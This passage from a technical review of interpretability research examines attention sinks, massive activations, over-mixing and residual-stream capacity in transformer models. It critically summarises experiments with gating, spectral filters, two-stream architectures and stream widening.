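|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output, entry by entry | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
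| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, ignoring the input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the destination token, and it could close. A gate on the values depends on the source token, so it cannot turn a head off at one destination but not another. The most informative comparison is the gate that never falls below 0.5, which is nearly the same but cannot close. It left the sink almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that heads in these models use the first token as an off switch. The improvement in perplexity is harder to interpret, since even the gate that cannot close improved it. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

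Xiao and colleagues had less success with a simpler change, adding 1 to the softmax's denominator. This lets the weights sum to less than one and is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way still relied on its first token. Its perplexity was 19.90 with that token and 29,214 without it. One possible reason is that the added term is fixed, so a head can use it only by pushing its scores for all the real tokens well below zero. With an ordinary sink, the head can raise the sink's score directly.

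### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks produce approximate no-ops, but they give a different reason why training favours sinks. Each attention layer mixes information between positions. Over many layers and long texts, the vectors at different positions can become so similar that the model loses the distinctions between tokens. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that attention to a sink slows it.

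Their argument rests on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)},$$

where $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A path is a route from $i$ to $j$ with one step per layer, and $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention that the heads of layer $\ell$ give to that step, plus a constant if the step stays at the same position. Attention to the sink leaves less for the steps between ordinary tokens, which lowers the bound. The derivation holds the attention weights fixed, although a change to a token would normally alter them too. Longer texts and deeper models with more heads have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that they would have stronger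 sinks.

Two comparisons fit the prediction. The first used models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, that differed only in the length of their training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common with longer texts, although all the models reached similar losses. The second used Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average was 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model. This comparison is less informative because depth, the number of heads and much else also differ between the models.

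They also changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed BOS. This fits the account, but removing BOS can also damage a model more generally, which could explain some of the extra spread. When they trained small models with BOS always first and then left it out, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

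### Sinks that write a shared vector

The argument so far concerns sinks with small values. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show that a head that writes a great deal can produce the same attention pattern. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In a no-op sink, the sink's value is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast sink, the value has an ordinary size and the head adds nearly the same substantial vector at every position.

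They first prove that a strong sink can produce a no-op only if its value is small. Suppose every position in some group gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, the head's output there has length at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. The sink's value $v_s$ then satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If a head puts 95 percent of its attention on the sink and its output is no longer than a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 16 percent of $V_{\max}$, because the other tokens receive too little attention to cancel a longer one.

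Attention maps alone are not enough to distinguish sinks that act as no-ops from sinks that broadcast. Fesser and colleagues compared the length of each sink's value vector with that of ordinary value vectors. They also measured the stable rank of the head's output across positions, which is close to 1 when all positions receive multiples of a single vector. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model from Meta, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of no-ops. Sinks in deeper layers matched the pattern expected of broadcasts, with value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of about 1.

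They then changed the sinks' values in pretrained models and measured the effect on the final patch vectors. Zeroing a no-op sink's value changed little. Giving it an ordinary token's value was much more disruptive, as was removing attention to it, which forces the head to attend to other tokens. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value had a large effect, but replacing it with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller one. This means the broadcast vector in these heads carries little information about the particular image and acts more like a constant that the head adds everywhere.

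Something similar may happen in language models, where any sizeable output from BOS would also be a constant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution in multimodal models as a bias shared across token outputs, and argues that a small value can still matter. But part of its evidence comes from removing the dominant dimensions of the sink's keys, which reduced attention to the sink and hurt performance. The no-op account also predicts this result, because a head that loses its sink has to write something else.

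Broadcast sinks can also prevent over-mixing. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at every position leaves the differences between positions unchanged. A perfect sink therefore avoids mixing tokens whether its value is large or small, so preventing over-mixing does not by itself require a no-op.

Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without the gate that Qiu and colleagues had used. With the gate, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The researchers conclude that an explicit way to turn heads off removes the need for no-op sinks but shifts shared communication towards broadcast sinks. When they also gave the model a separate route for adding a shared vector, and penalised attention for carrying one, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image.

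The rise in broadcast sinks is better supported than the fall in no-op sinks. These counts include any head in which at least 90 percent of positions give half their attention to the same token. If the threshold is raised to every position, the ungated model has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, which leaves almost nothing for gating to remove, while the rise in broadcast sinks remains. Each result comes from a single training run. The classification also uses the sink's value, which the head computes before the gate acts, so some of the new broadcast sinks could be in heads that write very little because their gates are closed.

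This finding is compatible with the near-disappearance of sinks that Qiu and colleagues reported in their language models. Their figure covers only attention to the first token, so it would not have included sinks elsewhere in the text.

### Sinks and the capacity of the stream

No-op sinks fit the view that the residual stream has limited capacity. A head that writes almost nothing causes little interference in later layers and leaves little for them to erase. If most of the strong sinks in Llama 3.1 405B have small value vectors, they could prevent a large amount of unwanted writing.

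But an unwanted write would do harm even in a stream with plenty of room. If the apostrophe head wrote a full-sized output at every token, later components that read its directions would receive a false signal, no matter how many other dimensions were free. The softmax explanation therefore requires only that a head's output is sometimes unwanted, because training would then favor quieting it whether or not space is scarce. Ran-Milo's theorem likewise doesn't depend on scarce space, since it holds for token vectors of five or more numbers, and a single head solves the task with no other component competing for space.

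The experiment with text length also suggests that scarce dimensions are not the main cause. Barbero and colleagues' small models went from almost no sinks to many when only the training texts became longer. The over-mixing account predicted this change directly, though longer texts could also make dimensions scarcer by giving each position more information to store.

Broadcast sinks take up space in the residual stream because they add a sizeable vector at every position. They may take up few dimensions, since each such head writes along roughly one direction, and later layers can learn to compensate for a vector that hardly varies. But a large shared vector can shrink everything else in the next component's normalised input. Even a no-op can require some writing, as L4.3594 has to add its output to the stream to keep L5.H0 inactive. If heads use no-op sinks to save space, these sinks should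 become more common when the stream is narrowed and the heads and training texts stay the same. None of these experiments varied only the stream's width.

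## Tests of whether these mechanisms save capacity

If the residual stream is short of space, there should be signs of this in what a model keeps there and in what happens when researchers change the stream. Researchers have removed parts of it, followed one very large signal through it, and trained models with other kinds of stream. Few of them set out to test the capacity view, but their results are relevant to it.

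### What the nearly unread directions hold

A model could use directions that barely affect the unembedding's output to store information for later layers without disturbing its next-token prediction. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, expected Meta's LLaMa2 models to use them this way for features that matter over long stretches of text.

Cancedda studied a broader set of directions than the effective null space. The stream of LLaMa2 13B has 5,120 dimensions. Cancedda sorted its directions by their singular values in the unembedding and cut them into 20 bands of 256. The last band, the 5 percent with the smallest singular values, is the dark subspace. A spectral filter keeps some bands and deletes the rest. If the columns of $V_j$ are the directions in band $j$, the filter that keeps the first $k$ bands multiplies the stream by

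$$\Phi_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j V_j^{\top}.$$

Cancedda applied such filters after one layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. When applied after layer 3 (counting from zero), even a mild filter raised the loss considerably, but the loss dropped suddenly once the filter also kept the dark band. The model therefore depends on something in that band, either information about the text or another kind of signal.

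A swap experiment separates the two. Cancedda replaced the filtered part of the stream with the same part from another prompt, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting it. BOS has the same stream in every prompt, so the swap changes every position except BOS. With the swap, the sudden drop disappeared, so the dark band mattered no more than its neighbours. The drop came back when Cancedda filtered only BOS's stream.

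So the model depends on the dark band mainly for a signal at BOS, the token that heads use as an attention sink. Because this signal is the same for every prompt, it stores nothing about the text. The band may still hold something at ordinary tokens, as long as it is no more important than what the other bands hold. Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons write to dark directions in LLaMA2 7B. Cancedda also found unusually large dark components in some later tokens that attract attention from many positions, but could not tell whether these tokens are extra sinks.

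Cancedda then built filters that always keep the dark band. One of them removes the five bands just above it, a quarter of all directions. Applying this filter after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda suggests that the stream may be running below full capacity, at least in some layers. But a rise of 0.27 means about 31 percent higher perplexity, so the model was using those 1,280 directions. Further training might have reduced the increase by letting the model adapt to losing them. The experiment suggests that a good part of the stream is used, but only lightly.

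### A signal that the model writes and later deletes

The signal at BOS is a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few fixed dimensions of the stream, usually at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They count each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64. Block 4, the MLP of the second layer, writes the massive activation. Cancedda found that the same MLP creates the sink signal in this model. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less in the same dimensions, so the value hardly changes until block 62 adds values of matching size and opposite sign.

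The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text, which turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. In the affected dimensions, block 4 has an output of roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the block's normalised input and $\lambda$ is very large. Almost any token will do. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

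Normalisation then divides the vector by its length, which leaves every entry near zero except the few huge ones. An attention head therefore computes almost the same key at the first position whatever the token was. If the head's usual queries match that key better than they match the others, the first token becomes its sink.

Models with sinks of this kind therefore also seem to literally delete a vector. This fits Janiak and colleagues' definition of erasure, since many heads read the vector before a late component cancels it. Sinks may still reduce erasure overall, because the model deletes one vector at one position, while the sink may prevent many heads from writing unwanted output at thousands of others.

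But the deletion probably happens too late to be for saving space. Block 62 has only two blocks after it. In Llama 3 8B the cancellation happens in the last block, so no later layer can use the cleared dimensions. More likely, the model deletes the vector because it has to make a prediction at the first position too. A huge vector in the dark subspace would leave that prediction nearly uniform, through the same mechanism that entropy neurons use. Cancedda observed that the last few layers of LLaMa2 13B first erase the BOS vector and then replace it with the model's prediction of how a text begins.

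### Compression in the middle layers

Because normalisation treats each position separately, a massive activation at BOS neither uses dimensions nor shrinks anything at other positions. It also displaces little at BOS itself, because there is no earlier text to represent. It probably displaces more in models without a BOS token, such as Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears on the first real token. Normalisation then obscures much of what distinguishes that token from any other.

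This matters for interpreting a result that seems to concern the whole stream. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, stacked the vectors at all positions into a matrix, one row per token, and measured how evenly its squared singular values were spread. In the middle layers a single direction dominated. They call this compression and prove that massive activations produce it. If $x_0$ is the first token's vector and $\theta_i$ the angle between it and the vector $x_i$ of token $i$, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

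$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert x_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The first term is enough to produce compression, whatever the other tokens' vectors are. Suppose 999 tokens have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other and to a BOS vector of length 1,000. One direction then accounts for 99.9 percent of the total squared length, but the other tokens still span 999 dimensions, the most that 999 vectors can. So this kind of compression does not imply that ordinary positions have little room or hold little information.

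Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer from this that the middle layers keep high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundant detail. Something like that may happen, but the theorem does not establish it, and a measure that left out the first row would be a better test. In their own experiments, simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors did best between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the network, which shows that the middle layers still hold plenty of information about the text.

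### Whether massive activations cause sinks

In fully trained Llama models, there is strong evidence of a causal link between massive activations and attention sinks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at BOS in LLaMA3 8B, the massive activation never formed, and the share of heads with at least 30 percent of their attention on BOS fell from 85–100 percent to zero. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, made a narrower change to the same model, holding only the three massive dimensions at ordinary values throughout the network. Average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while doing the same to three random dimensions had almost no effect.

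The same intervention left sinks intact in GPT-2 (0.547 before, 0.550 after) and Pythia-410M (0.640 before, 0.713 after). Li attributes this to architecture, since these two models use LayerNorm and Llama uses RMSNorm. That is plausible, but three models and eight text samples are too few to confirm it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks in Pythia-410M were generally weaker when massive activations were smaller, though the relationship was irregular. Their interventions weren't limited to three dimensions, so the sink signal in Pythia may be spread over more than three.

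Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise in a single layer and attention sinks arise in the next. This order supports the same conclusion as the order in Llama. Masking some dimensions of the attention heads' input weakened the sinks but did not remove them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model needs massive activations to develop sinks. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The table gives the share of heads with a sink (a position that receives over 30 percent of the head's attention on average), the largest activation and the perplexity.

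| Change to the baseline | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| An entry-by-entry function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| An input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| 512 heads of width 8 in place of 32 of width 128 | 11.0% | 1,205 | 10.7 |
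| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Two changes to normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions reduced the sinks but left the massive activations. Each phenomenon can therefore occur without the other, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they occur together because of where current models apply normalisation.

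This is compatible with the Llama interventions. If a trained model marks its sink with a massive activation, removing the activation removes the sink, but a model that could not form massive activations during training can learn to mark its sink in another way. Adding a gate, which gives heads an explicit off switch, nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations. This also suggests that massive activations mostly serve sinks where both occur. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model with about a billion parameters, where the largest activation was 17,536 without gates and 378 with them.

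### Changing the stream

Perhaps massive activations arise because one stream has to serve both as working memory and as the place where the model assembles its answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this by giving models two streams. Layers can write to the scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. They can only add to the protected stream $C$, which by the end of training is the only one the unembedding reads. After each attention or MLP block $\ell$,

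$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. If the double role causes massive activations, the protected stream should be free of them.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, and an outlier appeared in the protected stream at both sizes. The table shows results for the larger models. The outlier ratio compares the average size of the largest dimension with that of the median dimension. The last column compares the most prominent dimension's size at the first token with its average over all tokens.

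| Stream | Outlier ratio | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two-stream model, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two-stream model, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |

Vemula concludes that the outlier has a function, because the model rebuilds it in whichever stream it decodes from. The best evidence is a further run with a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream, in which the concentration on the first token rose to 4.69, although the outlier ratio fell slightly.

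The model with normalised queries and keys is a serious problem for this reading. It reached similar perplexity with only a small outlier that was no longer concentrated on the first token, so a model of this size can evidently do without the feature. Vemula replies that earlier work removed only the size of outliers and not their structure, but in this model the first-token structure disappeared too. There is also a simpler explanation for the rebuilding, which is that the map $P$ starts as the identity and so copies each dimension of the scratch stream to the same dimension of the protected one. The protected outlier is in the same dimension as the scratch outlier, as expected if it was just copied. The outlier in the standard model was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the two-stream model rebuilt the same feature. Each configuration had a single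 training run.

Two streams also give the model twice as many numbers at each position. The outlier ratio fell in both, as one would expect if a shortage of space had produced the outliers. But normalising queries and keys lowered it at least as much without adding any space.

The share of heads with a sink can also change a lot while the stream's width stays the same. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, widening each of 32 heads from 8 to 128 dimensions raised that share from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. The wider heads could also write to more directions, which might have increased competition for the stream. In a second comparison, they kept the total width of all heads fixed and divided it into fewer, wider heads. The share still rose, from 11.0 percent with 512 heads to 52.1 percent with 16. They think a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from all the others. If so,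 sinks depend on the space inside each head rather than the space in the stream.

Sun and colleagues' result on training length is harder to interpret. They conclude from the last row of their table that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, which covered only positions where that model's training had never scored a prediction. Sinks may not form at positions where predictions aren't scored. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found something similar in models of about a million parameters. The first token received 31.6 percent of attention when training scored every position and 4.9 percent when it scored only a final answer. When Sun and colleagues scored every position, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with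 a sink only from 42 to 46 percent. This gives little support to Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training texts produce more sinks, though Barbero and colleagues used much smaller models and started from shorter texts.

Rizwan and colleagues also replaced the stream's running sum, so that each layer read a learned weighted average of what earlier groups of layers had produced. The average peak activation fell by 60 percent, from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the first token rose from 18.3 to 20.2 percent. Like the larger experiments, this suggests that massive activations and sinks are separable, but the evidence is weak. Attention to the first token varied widely between training runs, and neither model learned the retrieval task. Part of the fall in peak activation is also automatic, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest of its inputs.

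### Making the stream wider

The most direct test would change the stream's width and nothing else. This is difficult in an ordinary transformer, where every component's weights must match the stream's width, so widening it also adds parameters and computation. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) avoids this by storing a matrix instead of a vector at each position. One side of the matrix can grow without changing the model's core computations. With model size, data and computing budget fixed, a larger stream always gave a lower loss. A model with 4,096 numbers at each position reached the same loss as one with 768, the width of GPT-2 Small, using 23 percent less computation and 25 percent fewer training tokens. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) found a gain from widening at every model size it tested, from 70 to 626 million parameters, on top of the gain from extra normalisation.

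These results are better evidence that width limits models than any count of neurons and dimensions. They are also hard to reconcile with the signs of unused capacity in Oskin's small model and in LLaMa2. Both findings could hold because a model may use some directions only lightly and still benefit from having more, if extra directions reduce interference or make training easier. The loss alone cannot distinguish these reasons, and it provides no information about sinks or entropy neurons. But streams that can grow independently would let researchers check whether no-op sinks and erasure become rarer with width.
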